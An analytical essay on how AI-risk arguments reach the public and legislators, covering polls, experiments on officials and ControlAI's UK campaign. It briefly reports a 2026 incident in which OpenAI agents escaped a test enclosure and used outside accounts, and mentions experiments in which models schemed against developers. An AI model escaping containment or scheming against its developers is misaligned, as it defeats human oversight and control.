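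Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) examined what followed earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Birkland calls an event "focusing" if it is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or suggests that worse could follow, concentrates the harm on a place or a group, and becomes known to the public and policymakers at about the same time. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 had all these features. Congress had argued over oil-spill legislation for more than a decade, and passed it within 18 months of the spill. Birkland also found that an event's effect on policy depends heavily on whether an organised group of experts is ready to use it. Scientists and engineers who wanted safer buildings formed such a group for earthquakes, but for a long time there was none for hurricanes.

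The July incident was a weak focusing event by this definition. It was sudden and suggested that worse could follow, but it damaged one technology company and produced no images like those of oil-covered seabirds after a spill. Weeks later, most people in the Engagious groups still hadn't heard of it. Before the incident, Ipsos pollster Alec Tyson had said that for a new issue to break through nationally, "it has to be a pretty acute or powerful concern" (TechYes, 2026).

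The timing was also poor. The House was in recess until November, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, so even a strong public reaction in September could not have produced a quick federal law. Meanwhile, six AI developers agreed with Trump on voluntary safety principles, which have no stated consequences for companies that ignore them, according to CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*. A symbolic agreement like this can end a brief opportunity to legislate, because legislators who would rather not vote can say that someone has already dealt with the problem.

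### Polls and searches before and after

If the incident changed national opinion, the answers to poll questions asked both before and after July 2026 should differ. CNA's report, the Quinnipiac survey and Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) provide four such questions.

| Answer | Before the incident | After it |
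|---|---|---|
| AI could get out of control and put humanity's future at risk (voters) | About 62% (August 2025) | 62% (October) |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life | Little different (March 2026) | 53% (September) |
| The country needs more regulation of AI | 60% (December 2025) | 66% (October) |
| AI is among the top five issues for the president and Congress | 7% (December 2025) | 11% (August), 16% (September), 21% (October) |

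Belief in the danger hardly changed and support for regulation rose a little, but the share of people who chose AI as a priority tripled to 21 percent. This is roughly what we would expect from Kingdon's work, since events tend to change which issues people think about more than their opinions on those issues. AI was still far behind the cost of living, which 61 percent chose.

The dates make it hard to attribute the rise to the incident, though. The August figure came after the news broke but was only four points above December's. The other ten points came between August and early October. During September, a researcher publicly left Anthropic, saying that AI could wipe out humanity, and the heads of the largest AI companies called for a slowdown. The midterm campaign was also under way, with hundreds of advertisements about data centres. Salience had also been rising before any of this.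 In January, Blue Rose Research (2026) found that AI ranked only 29th among 39 issues but had gained more in importance over the previous year than any other.

September's warnings also reached more people. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 69 percent of Americans said they had followed the news about companies calling for a slowdown. In Britain, the polling firm Opinium found almost one in four adults had stopped using AI or were using it less because of recent warnings. In LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*, Opinium's associate director, Priya Minhas, said the warnings from people inside the industry were "cutting through".

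Internet searches suggest the same thing. Google searches for "will AI kill us all?" rose by more than 5,000 percent from August to September. Independent en Español's *¿Cómo sobrevivir a un apocalipsis de IA?* connects this increase with the Anthropic researcher's warning. Such a steep rise usually starts from very few searches, so the number of worried people may still be modest. But the rise also means that August, the first full month after the incident, had less than a fiftieth of September's searches.

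So the public seems to have reacted more to insiders' warnings than to the incident, the reverse of the focus groups' reaction. One likely reason is that Engagious told its participants the whole story, while most of the public saw at most a headline about two technology companies. The messengers also differed, since a scientist who resigns gives up a salary to speak out, while an executive who warns about AI keeps selling it.

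Conservatives as a whole have not become more worried either. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that between 2023 and September 2026, the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42 to 61 percent, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44. Experts' warnings were in the news for much of that time, so this fits Engagious's claim that warnings convince liberals but not conservatives. It also fits a simpler explanation, that conservatives followed a president who opposed regulation. Either way, two months after the incident, an account of it that persuades conservatives in a focus group had not visibly persuaded conservatives nationwide.

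The incident may still have helped by making September's warnings easier to believe, but these polls can't separate its effect from that of the warnings. They also can't show a lasting shift, because the latest were taken less than four months after the incident.

### How the argument can fail

Concern about AI has faded before. In 2023, 46 percent of Americans told YouGov that they were very or somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race. By the end of 2024, the figure was 36 percent in a smaller YouGov survey reported by MarketingProfs. YouGov found that concern began rising again after March 2025, but Hugging Face cannot have been the cause. A campaign that waits for an incident before drafting its bill may finish after most people have forgotten the incident.

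People may also draw a smaller lesson from the event than the campaigner does. A hack naturally suggests a need for better computer security. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* describes an October poll in which 73 percent of Americans saw a high risk of AI hacking secure systems and only 33 percent saw a high risk of human extinction. In the Quinnipiac survey, 52 percent were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm and 33 percent about autonomous agents, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported a similar pattern. Someone with those priorities could respond to the incident by asking for tougher laws against hackers.

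Even the standard precaution of requiring more tests before release doesn't fit the incident well. The agents escaped during a test, so such a law would not obviously have stopped them and might have given them more chances to escape. The incident better supports rules on how companies contain the systems they are testing and how quickly they must report a failure.

An incident that creates an opening for legislation can lead to a different law from the one advocates intended. Senator Estes Kefauver had spent years attacking high drug prices when Americans learned in 1962 that thalidomide, a sedative sold mainly abroad, had caused severe birth defects. Within months, Congress passed a law that required companies to prove that their drugs worked but left out Kefauver's main measures on prices.

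An opponent can accept all the facts and still call the incident a testing error. They can argue that OpenAI built a poor enclosure for one experiment and will build a better one next time, so the incident shows nothing about AI in general. This reply is stronger than Trump's description of AI warnings as a "hoax", which is hard to defend when both companies confirm the attack.

A made-up example shows how much the reply matters. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20 percent chance that companies can't reliably contain their most capable systems. If she believes an incident like this had a 60 percent chance of happening in that case and 20 percent otherwise, hearing about it should raise her estimate to 43 percent. If the opponent persuades her that careless testing would probably have caused such an incident anyway, raising the second figure to 50 percent, her estimate should rise only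 to 23 percent. It would then take about six independent incidents to raise her estimate to 43 percent.

Engagious doesn't report how its participants would have responded to this. They heard an opposition script promising longer lives, more food and a patient tutor for every child, and found most of it unconvincing. A sensible industry spokesman wouldn't answer an account of a break-in with promises like these, so the August result probably overstates how persuasive the incident would be in a real debate.

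Supporters can also damage the argument by exaggerating it. Society Speaks' *The Hugging Face hack* (2026) quotes a commentator who feared a "full-blown AI takeover within months" and another who was "feeling a bit sad about our impending extinction". If the months pass without a takeover, the audience has a reason to doubt the next warning, and perhaps the incident too. Unlike the executives' warnings, the account of the incident didn't require listeners to rely on anyone's judgement about the future, and attaching a prediction to it loses that advantage.

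Honest campaigners can also get the facts wrong, because what is known about a recent incident keeps changing. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI revised its description of the incident after the first reports. It disclosed that the agents had made limited use of four accounts on outside services, and said that Astra, its forthcoming model, was not involved. Anyone who had told a legislator in July that OpenAI's newest system had escaped would have had to correct the claim. OpenAI had still not published its technical report in mid-August, when Engagious was running its second round. Dubach recommends dating each claim and correcting it openly, which makes a speech less dramatic but gives opponents fewer errors to expose.

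## What experiments on legislators and officials show

A legislator who hears about the Hugging Face incident, unlike someone in a focus group, has hundreds of other subjects to deal with. According to the advocacy group Consumer Federation of America (2025), American state legislators introduced nearly 250,000 bills in one year, and the roughly 1,000 bills on AI in 2025 would be about 0.4 percent of such a total. Many state legislators also work part-time and have few staff. Zelizer (2018), in *Legislating while Learning*, describes how the Texas House unanimously passed a resolution in 1971 praising Albert DeSalvo, the Boston Strangler, for his unconventional work on "population control". The sponsor meant it as a prank on colleagues who didn't read what they passed.

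A legislator may also have to explain her vote to constituents, party leaders, reporters and lobbyists who opposed it, so she needs an argument she can repeat. This might favour the prudential argument, since "we test drugs before we sell them" takes one sentence, while the theory-heavy case takes several minutes. Having to explain her vote might also lead her to skip the argument and ask a colleague she trusts.

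### Emails to 7,300 legislative offices

For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank in late 2021 to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices, nearly all of those in the United States. They randomly sent each office one of six emails, each pairing one of three kinds of content with a frame about either economic and technological competition or ethics. Every email invited the legislator to a webinar that December.

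Schiff and Schiff counted an office as engaged if someone there clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it.

| Content of the email | What it offered | Engagement (control = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Background only (control) | A description of the think tank and a link to its website | 100 |
| Expert information | Neutral facts about AI and a fact sheet | 128 |
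| Narrative | A story, such as the rivalry with China or the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams because of facial recognition | 134 |

Narratives engaged offices as well as expert information did. This surprised Schiff and Schiff, and it should surprise anyone who assumes that officials want only technical material on a technical subject. The frame also made no difference to engagement, and this was true of both parties.

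These are relative increases, which can make a small change look large. If 10 percent of control offices engaged, for example, then 12.8 percent of those sent expert information did, and 13.4 percent of those sent a narrative. With about 2,400 offices for each kind of content, the experiment could reliably detect a difference between the two only if it was at least about 2.7 points, nearly as large as the advantage of expert information over the control email. Detecting a 0.6-point difference would take about 49,000 offices per group, several times more than the country has. With these hypothetical figures, "just as effective" would mean only that neither kind of content was much more effective than the other.

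The experiment measured attention, not agreement, and an assistant may have clicked the links. The emails also linked to different things. If few people wanted to read a think tank's website, both of the other emails would look more effective by comparison.

Schiff and Schiff ran the experiment about a year before ChatGPT came out. They found more engagement in states with less experience of AI policy and in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions. States have since dealt with hundreds of AI bills, so a similar email would probably attract less interest today.

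The emails also don't match the arguments that campaigners for frontier regulation choose between. Williams's arrest is an example of an everyday harm. The expert information loosely resembles an argument from authority, but a neutral fact sheet is very different from a scientist's warning that AI could escape human control. The experiment also didn't compare an appeal to ordinary caution with an argument based on a theory of how advanced AI would behave.

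### Whether officials follow evidence

In *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?*, Lee (2022) tested whether officials ignore evidence that contradicts their politics. In a national survey, Lee showed local and state policymakers in the United States established expert findings on three policy debates, chosen so that some would be unwelcome to Republicans and others to Democrats. The policymakers' beliefs and policy preferences moved towards the evidence whether or not it suited their party. Coppock had found much the same among the public.

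Lee's word "established" matters for frontier AI because some arguments for regulation rest on findings and others on forecasts. A campaigner can tell a legislator that testers found a dangerous ability in a particular system, which reasonable people need not dispute. The claim that AI will probably escape human control is a forecast, and experts disagree about it. Lee's result gives some reason to expect officials to accept the finding, but much less reason to expect them to accept the forecast.

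For *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) ran experiments with 2,150 Brazilian municipalities to test whether evidence changes officials' beliefs and government policy. In one, mayors were willing to pay to learn the results of policy evaluations, valued studies with larger samples more, and changed their beliefs when they saw the results. In another, the researchers told some mayors about studies showing that reminder letters get people to pay their taxes. Those mayors' municipalities became 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters.

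That is a large effect for a briefing, but the policy was unusually easy to adopt. A mayor can send the letters without a legislature's approval, and they cost little and raise money she can spend. An AI testing law needs a majority and imposes costs on companies that can afford lobbyists, and if it works, nobody sees the disaster it prevented. Hjort and colleagues show that good evidence can change what governments do when there are few other obstacles.

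Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, ran experiments with policymakers at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops. Participants gave more weight to results that were better than they had expected than to results that were worse, and they paid too little attention to how uncertain the results were. If legislators respond to evidence about AI risk in the same way, they may discount a warning because it is bad news, and they may treat "somewhere between 1 and 30 percent" as a single number, which would help whichever side states its number first. The workshops dealt with the effects of aid programmes, so applying these findings to AI is a guess.

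### Fifteen minutes with a legislator

Zelizer measured an outcome closer to a vote. He worked as an unpaid intern for a group of legislators in an unnamed southern state who were interested in veterans' affairs. In 2015 he prepared briefings on 16 real veterans' bills and approached 76 of the 99 members of the state's lower house. He picked four of the bills at random for each member. He then met nearly all of the members in person, gave them a one-page report on each of their four bills, and discussed the bills with them for about 15 minutes.

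Afterwards Zelizer checked which bills members had cosponsored, meaning they had publicly added their names to them, a much stronger commitment than clicking on a link. Members cosponsored 8.1 percent of the bills he hadn't briefed them on and 13.5 percent of those he had, a difference of 5.4 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.1 to 9.6). In an interview with Grossmann (2022), *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise*, Zelizer described the effect as roughly one extra cosponsor for every 20 legislators briefed on a bill.

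The reports were plain. One concerned a state scholarship that stopped paying after a student had taken a set number of courses. Students training to be army officers had to take extra courses, so they reached the limit early. The report described the problem, the current law, the proposed exemption and its cost of at least $200,000 a year. It made no appeal to emotion or grand theory. Zelizer tested no other style of briefing, so we can't tell whether the plain style caused the result. The scholarship bill failed anyway, probably because of its cost.

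The content of Zelizer's briefings seems to have mattered, beyond reminding busy legislators that the bills existed. The briefings raised cosponsorship by 5.8 points for bills that reached the floor, which everyone would eventually have heard about, and by 5.2 points for the rest. However, each figure rests on a small number of briefings.

Votes on a bill with a drafting error are more direct evidence that legislators listened. Zelizer criticized the bill in his briefings, and its sponsor corrected the error before the vote. Of the members he hadn't briefed on the bill, 93 percent voted for it, but support was about 17 points lower among those he had. The briefed members seem to have held the error against the bill even after it was fixed. However, this is one bill, with only about 19 briefed members, and Zelizer singled it out after seeing the results. If the pattern is real, when a critic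 tells legislators early about a mistake in an AI bill, some of them may still oppose the bill after the sponsor fixes it.

The briefings mostly worked on members who were already inclined to help the bill's sponsor. Zelizer estimated that inclination from how often each member had cosponsored the sponsor's other bills. Among members with average support for the sponsor, a briefing raised cosponsorship from 5.1 to 10.7 percent, but it had little effect on those who rarely supported the sponsor. This difference was statistically significant when he measured support in the same session, but not when he measured it in the previous session.

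This result and Lee's finding that officials accept even unwelcome evidence could both be true, although they seem to conflict. Cosponsoring a bill is a yes-or-no decision. If a briefing makes every legislator slightly more favourable, those who were close to signing will sign, while opponents will soften slightly but still not sign. A campaign with time for 20 meetings would then gain more signatures by meeting likely supporters than by meeting its fiercest critics.

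### Persuading the colleague others ask

Legislators often decide by following a colleague who knows the subject, which political scientists call taking a cue. Zelizer could measure this because most members shared an office suite with another member. In 2016 he repeated the experiment with 81 legislators and 16 new bills, then combined the data from both years. The table shows how much each kind of exposure raised cosponsorship, adjusted for differences between bills and between members.

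| Who received the briefing | Rise in cosponsorship |
|---|---|
| The member only | 4.5 points |
| The officemate only | 3.5 points |
| Both | 11.8 points |

Briefing one legislator therefore seems to have influenced an officemate whom Zelizer had not briefed on the bill. Zelizer later told Grossmann that the effect on officemates was about 60 percent as large as the direct effect, somewhat less than these figures imply. He suspects that much of the effect on officemates passed through the legislators' assistants, who sat together in the outer room and talked all day.

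The figure for pairs in which both members received the briefing is less certain, because it depends on the adjustment and on only 88 cases. It is larger than the other two figures combined, which would mean that hearing about a bill twice has an extra effect. But before the adjustment, members in those pairs cosponsored 19.7 percent of the bills, slightly less than the 20.8 percent among members who were the only one briefed. The adjustment is reasonable, because the bills he briefed people on happened to be more popular.

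Officemates raised cosponsorship by 8.6 points on bills that reached the floor, but by only 0.3 points on bills that failed in committee. Apparently, members don't ask a colleague about a bill until they have to vote on it.

Evidence from Congress is mixed. Rogowski and Sinclair (2012), in *Estimating the Causal Effects of Social Interaction with Endogenous Networks*, used the lottery that assigns offices to new members and found no sign that neighbours influenced each other's positions. But sharing a corridor may be a weaker link than sharing an office, and Zelizer's officemates had usually chosen each other. Christian Fong, whom Grossmann also interviewed, studied members of Congress who joined a committee in the middle of a session. After they joined, colleagues who had often cosponsored their bills voted with them about four more times per session on the committee's subjects. The members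 weren't randomly assigned to committees, but the timing makes it plausible that colleagues were following their new expertise.

On frontier AI, legislators may turn to colleagues with technical backgrounds. New Jersey State Policy Lab (2024) describes state legislators with degrees in science or engineering as trusted sources of scientific information for their colleagues. Axios' *The exclusive Democratic group chat shaping AI policy* (2026) reports that some Democratic state legislators share bill language and information about industry lobbying in a private chat called "Frontier AI Legislators".

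If a few members guide the rest, a campaign may need two kinds of argument. The member who becomes the expert will face hard questions, so she needs to know why anyone thinks control of AI could fail and what the best objections are. Her colleagues may need to know only that she has looked into it and supports the bill. They would be relying on the authority of someone they have worked with for years, rather than that of the head of an AI company.

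Outside campaigners may find it harder to persuade legislators through briefings than Zelizer did. In 2016 an advocate for a veterans' interest group also briefed some legislators, and those briefings seem to have had very little effect. The caucus, by contrast, included members of both parties and hadn't endorsed any of the bills.

Veterans' bills are also an easy subject. Nearly everyone wants to help veterans, and none of the 579 lobbyists registered in the state represented veterans' groups. Zelizer expects colleagues to have much less influence on contested issues, where legislators already know more. Frontier AI is contested, and Axios reports that political groups pushing for lighter regulation are spending record amounts against state candidates who want tougher rules. A legislator who reads a campaigner's one-page report on an AI bill can expect to get a report from the other side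 too.

### What officials thought in 2022 and 2023

Officials' views of AI changed quickly after ChatGPT's release, without any experimental intervention. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 524 elected county, town and city officials in spring 2022 and 504 in spring 2023 for *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*.

| Answer | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| The government should regulate AI | 56% | 74% |
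| – Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| – Republicans | 43% | 68% |
| AI's overall effect up to 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |
| AI's overall effect up to 2100 will be positive | 37% | 22% |

The 18-point rise in support for regulation is far larger than chance would produce in samples of this size. It is also several times larger than the effect of Zelizer's briefings, although saying yes in a survey is much easier than cosponsoring a bill. Hatz and colleagues can't show that ChatGPT caused the rise, because other events that year may also have raised support. But ChatGPT, which officials could try for themselves, may well have raised support more than any argument about AI had.

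The officials worried mostly about familiar harms. Across the two surveys, 83 percent expected AI to increase surveillance and 69 percent expected more misinformation. Stricter data privacy rules had the support of 80 percent, and 72 percent favoured rules to make sure AI systems in use are safe, robust and fair. Only 30 percent felt well enough informed to make decisions about AI, while 52 percent did not. Whoever briefs these less informed officials first may be able to persuade them, which fits Schiff and Schiff's finding that offices in less experienced states engaged more.

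These surveys are now dated, because the officials answered before AI agents could do hours of work alone and before AI companies spent heavily on elections. County officials also don't vote on frontier AI laws, and there is little newer evidence about the legislators who do. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff surveyed 129 state legislators in 44 states for *How New Issues Become Polarized*, a study of how the parties came to divide over AI. Even if those legislators were a random sample, each percentage would have a margin of error of nearly nine points.

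### The trial nobody seems to have run

Nobody appears to have randomly given legislators either a prudential or a theory-heavy case for the same frontier AI law and then recorded their votes, but experiments on other subjects have measured votes. Bergan (2009), in *Does Grassroots Lobbying Work?*, found that emails from supporters of a smoke-free workplace bill made New Hampshire legislators more likely to vote for it. Butler and Nickerson (2011), in *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?*, found that New Mexico legislators randomly chosen to receive poll results from their districts on a spending proposal voted more in line with their constituents. Both experiments suggest that legislators may care more about who wants a law than about the reasoning behind it.

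A trial comparing two arguments in one legislature would have few participants. In a chamber of 100 members, 50 would hear each argument. If about half the chamber supported the bill, the trial could reliably detect only a difference in support of about 28 percentage points or more. Floor votes are also often lopsided, and some bills never get one. Only six of Zelizer's first 16 bills reached the floor, and only one of those drew any votes against.

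Measuring cosponsorship gives researchers more observations, because each legislator can decide whether to cosponsor several bills. Suppose one argument raised cosponsorship to 14 percent and the other to 12 percent. Detecting that difference would take about 4,400 briefings per argument, counting each bill a legislator hears about as one briefing. If each legislator heard about four bills, researchers would have to meet around 2,200 legislators across both arguments, or 30 percent of all American state legislators. They would also need four frontier AI bills in every legislature they visited.

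Academics also have an ethical reason to hesitate, because an experiment on a contested AI bill could decide whether it passed, which would affect everyone in the state. Zelizer used only bills with broad support in both parties, partly so that his experiment would be unlikely to change policy, and he got approval from party leaders.

This objection doesn't apply in the same way to campaigners, who are trying to change policy anyway. Groups such as ControlAI already brief dozens of legislators. A group that doesn't know which of two honest arguments works better would lose nothing by choosing one at random before each meeting and recording what the legislator did next, such as asking for a second meeting, signing a statement or sponsoring a bill. From its own records, a single group could detect only a very large difference. Groups in several countries could pool their records, provided they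 agreed beforehand what to count and published the result even if their favourite argument did worse.

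## Telling UK parliamentarians about extinction risk

In Britain, ControlAI told legislators openly that AI might cause human extinction, though its campaign wasn't a trial of that kind. García Martínez writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that MPs and their staff all made the same prediction when ControlAI first showed them a statement for parliamentarians to sign: "Nobody will add their name to a statement with the word extinction in it." By 5 May 2026, 125 parliamentarians had signed it.

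This is the strongest apparent counterexample to the view that legislators avoid talk of extinction. Its weight as evidence depends partly on what the 125 signed.

### A statement in three parts

The statement has three short paragraphs, and each makes a different kind of argument.

| What the paragraph claims | Kind of argument | What a signatory has to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority | Authority | That these people said so, and perhaps that they are right |
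| Specialised AI helps science, growth and public services, but superintelligence would endanger national and global security | Prudential in tone, but based on a forecast | That a system of this kind would be dangerous |
| Britain can have the benefits and limit the risks by keeping its promise of binding rules for the most powerful AI | Prudential | That the government should do what it promised |

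The word "extinction" appears only in the first paragraph of the statement, as part of a warning attributed to experts. A parliamentarian could sign while privately doubting that AI could kill everyone, because the experts did give that warning. The most disputed claim is in the second paragraph and concerns security.

The third paragraph gave both sides of the House a reason to sign. Before it won the 2024 election, Labour had promised binding rules for the most powerful AI, so a Labour MP could sign out of loyalty to the manifesto and an opposition MP could sign to embarrass the government. The promised law still hadn't appeared by September 2026, and peers (members of the House of Lords) were complaining, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

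The statement omits most of the theory-heavy argument, including the claims that a capable system can have any goal, that most goals reward seeking power, and that future generations matter greatly. It also doesn't call for a ban. The 125 signatures therefore aren't evidence of how well a theory-heavy argument would do by itself. They do refute the prediction that no one would sign a statement containing the word "extinction", but they can't show that the word helped, because a version without it might have attracted 60 signatures or 200.

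### Two ways to open a briefing

García Martínez writes that an adviser who begins with "AI poses an extinction risk" will probably be asked "How so?" She will then have to prove the claim herself, though she works for a campaign group and has no scientific standing. The adviser would also have to talk about AI escaping human control before explaining how AI works.

She prefers to begin by saying that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and the heads of AI companies have signed a statement comparing the risk to pandemics and nuclear war. She shows the parliamentarian the list of names and explains who the scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are. Some parliamentarians look surprised or uncomfortable as they read, and she tells them she felt the same when she saw that the people building AI had signed. Then she explains why the signatories are concerned.

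Both openings make much the same claim, but the second gives parliamentarians a reason to listen to the explanation. In the rest of a 45-minute briefing, García Martínez explains that developers train an AI system instead of writing it line by line, so they can't simply read what it will do. She also describes experiments in which models schemed, compares AI with other high-risk industries, and cites a YouGov poll, commissioned with ControlAI, in which 87 percent of Britons wanted developers to prove that their systems are safe before release. A parliamentarian who signs afterwards may have responded to any one of these points.

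Besides the complaint that regulation doesn't work, she had to answer several other objections.

| Objection | Her reply | What the reply leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Company heads exaggerate the danger to attract investors | Independent scientists agree, Hinton left Google to speak out, and some employees risked millions of dollars in shares | Sincere people can still be wrong |
| ChatGPT is "only good for chicken recipes" | Real examples show more worrying behaviour | Odd behaviour in a test is a long way from catastrophe |
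| A company's board would stop a dangerous system | Do boards always prevent harm? | A sceptic need only think that boards usually stop the worst |
| Only a conscious or evil machine would scheme | It need only work out that its developer's strategy doesn't serve its goals best | Whether it would have long-term goals of its own |

The last reply brings back the theory-heavy argument, since it assumes that a system could have goals its developer didn't intend. García Martínez can leave that premise out of the statement, but she will have to discuss it once someone asks a good question.

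One parliamentarian stopped García Martínez halfway through an explanation to ask what they could do, and said it was possible to "go home very aware and still not know what to do". She now mentions practical steps much earlier. Signing the statement is an easy step, which may be part of why so many people agreed to it.

### How many said yes

By mid-May 2025, García Martínez had briefed more than 70 parliamentarians, and about one in three of those ControlAI met had signed. A year later the rate was about 48.5 percent, according to lgonza and a co-author, both members of Torchbearer Community, which works with ControlAI.

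The later rate, 48.5 percent, covers only politicians who hadn't supported the campaign before their meeting, and excludes anyone who signed by email or in person before the meeting began. ControlAI had held just over 160 meetings by then. Even if each had been with a different parliamentarian, that rate would give about 78 signatures, so at least 45 of the 125 signatories must have signed another way.

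The exclusion makes the rate a fairer measure of what a briefing achieves, because it removes people who needed no persuading. But the rate also leaves out everyone who ignored or declined ControlAI's invitation. Andrea (2026), a post summarising the campaign's results, says ControlAI began by contacting all British lawmakers. There are roughly 1,700 if we include the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, so about 7 percent signed. Many of the others probably never read the email, so we can't assume they rejected the argument.

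If the two rates count the same thing, roughly six in ten of those briefed after May 2025 signed. García Martínez's explanation is that the first ten supporters were the hardest to win over, because signing felt risky when nobody else had done it. After 40 or 50 had signed, supporters began introducing her to colleagues. This fits Zelizer's finding that a briefing also affects the legislator in the next office. These introductions also make the later signatures weaker evidence that the argument itself was persuasive, since some of those parliamentarians may mainly have been following people they trusted.

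García Martínez describes growth after that point as "non-linear", meaning that each new supporter took less effort. The published totals don't show the count speeding up. ControlAI had passed 100 supporters by about December 2025, or roughly eight a month if it started a year earlier. It then added about 25 in five months. At the end of July, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) still gave the total as "more than 125". By then, the campaign may have moved its effort to debates and bills, or run short of easily persuaded people.

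Without a control group, nobody can tell how many parliamentarians would have signed after a different briefing or just a polite request. The people who accepted a meeting were probably more curious or more worried than those who didn't. Signing also carried little political risk, since it committed nobody to a vote and peers don't face voters. All the rates come from ControlAI or its allies. The allies disclose that some ControlAI staff founded their group and that ControlAI could comment on a draft of their assessment.

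In the campaign's favour, 126 of the first 140 briefings reached a parliamentarian in person, whereas an email experiment may measure only what an assistant clicked on. García Martínez also discounts parliamentarians' praise, because she knows they are polite to visitors. She instead counts signatures, introductions and offers to host events, which are harder to fake.

### Eight other campaigns

Lgonza and a co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and concluded that it was among the fastest and most efficient they had found. The comparison is demanding because they chose well-known and fairly successful campaigns, but their figures support a more modest conclusion.

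They put ControlAI's signatories at 8.9 percent of all parliamentarians, ahead of the 6.8 percent of local councillors who signed a pledge organised by the Palestine Solidarity Campaign. With 125 signatories, that share implies a total of about 1,400 parliamentarians, which is roughly the size of the two houses at Westminster. But 32 of the 125 sit in the devolved legislatures, which had about 280 members between them. The share is 6.6 percent if we count only Westminster (93 out of 1,400), and 7.4 percent if we include the devolved members in both the signatories and the total. ControlAI's share was therefore close to that of the councillors' pledge, but it took sixteen months to reach rather than two. The allies reply that councillors are easier to recruit and that the pledge drew on decades of activism.

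The speed comparison also mixes MPs with peers and devolved members. The 93 signatories at Westminster were split almost equally between the two houses, so about 46 were MPs. The table compares only MPs, for the campaigns where the figures allow it.

| Campaign | MPs recruited | Time taken | MPs per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Big Ask (a climate change law) | 412 | 3.5 years | 118 |
| People's Pledge (a referendum on the EU) | 87 | 12 months | 87 |
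| Zero Hour (a climate and nature law) | 192 | 5.5 years | 35 |
| ControlAI | About 46 | 16 months | 35 |
| Conservative Environment Network | More than 130 at its peak | 15 years | About 9 |

By this measure, ControlAI recruited MPs as quickly as Zero Hour but much more slowly than the two fastest campaigns. lgonza counts from December 2024. If we counted from September 2024, when García Martínez says the briefings began, ControlAI would be slower than Zero Hour.

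ControlAI had about three people working on Parliament, compared with ten to twenty for the Big Ask, three to five for the People's Pledge, and one or two for Zero Hour. So the People's Pledge and Zero Hour probably recruited more MPs per person than ControlAI did. The allies consider ControlAI's request harder than the People's Pledge's, but that is debatable because ControlAI's statement asked the government to keep an existing promise.

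Their best argument is that the issue was new. Before the People's Pledge began, 61 percent of the public wanted a referendum, and Zero Hour started after Parliament had declared a climate emergency. ControlAI started with no contacts in Parliament and a subject many members had never considered. Matching Zero Hour from that position is impressive, though it doesn't make ControlAI the fastest. The Big Ask also ended in an Act of Parliament, which ControlAI had not achieved.

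### From signatures to a bill

Some parliamentarians soon went further than the statement. In a House of Lords debate on 8 January 2026, a peer asked the government to publicly recognise that superintelligence threatens humanity with extinction, prevent its development in Britain and seek an international ban (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The peer did not attribute the extinction claim to anyone else.

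The legislation that followed relied on national security arguments. In March, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill, new clause 12 (NC12), which he had drafted with ControlAI's help. It would have let ministers give themselves the power to shut down data centres, or the AI systems in them, during an emergency. The text in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) defines such an emergency by its likely effects, including disruption of essential services and "severe, large-scale harm to human life". Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reported that ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, argued that Britain "is not truly sovereign on AI" if it can't shut AI systems down.

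Eleven MPs from several parties backed the amendment, but it never came to a vote. In votes on 16 June, the Commons rejected three other amendments and passed the bill, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). When a peer proposed a similar power in September, the government rejected it. LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who said that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models there wouldn't stop anyone from developing them elsewhere. The spokesperson accepted that AI may be dangerous but disputed that a British rule would help, a premise that received less attention in the briefings.

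On 8 September, Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI had drafted. It would make developing superintelligence a crime and require ministers to seek a worldwide ban. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* quotes the bill's definition of superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage British security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the human authorities responsible.

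Defining superintelligence by what it can do makes the ban easier to accept, because someone who thinks no such system will ever exist can expect the ban never to apply. But a developer may not know whether a system is superintelligent until after building it, so the bill also lets the government monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources and earlier systems that could lead to superintelligence. A sceptic has good reason to oppose these powers, because they would affect existing companies straight away.

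Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Supporting a ban against the government's wishes is a stronger commitment than asking it to keep a promise. If all of them had also signed the original statement, they would be about three-quarters of its signatories at Westminster, but some may not have signed it.

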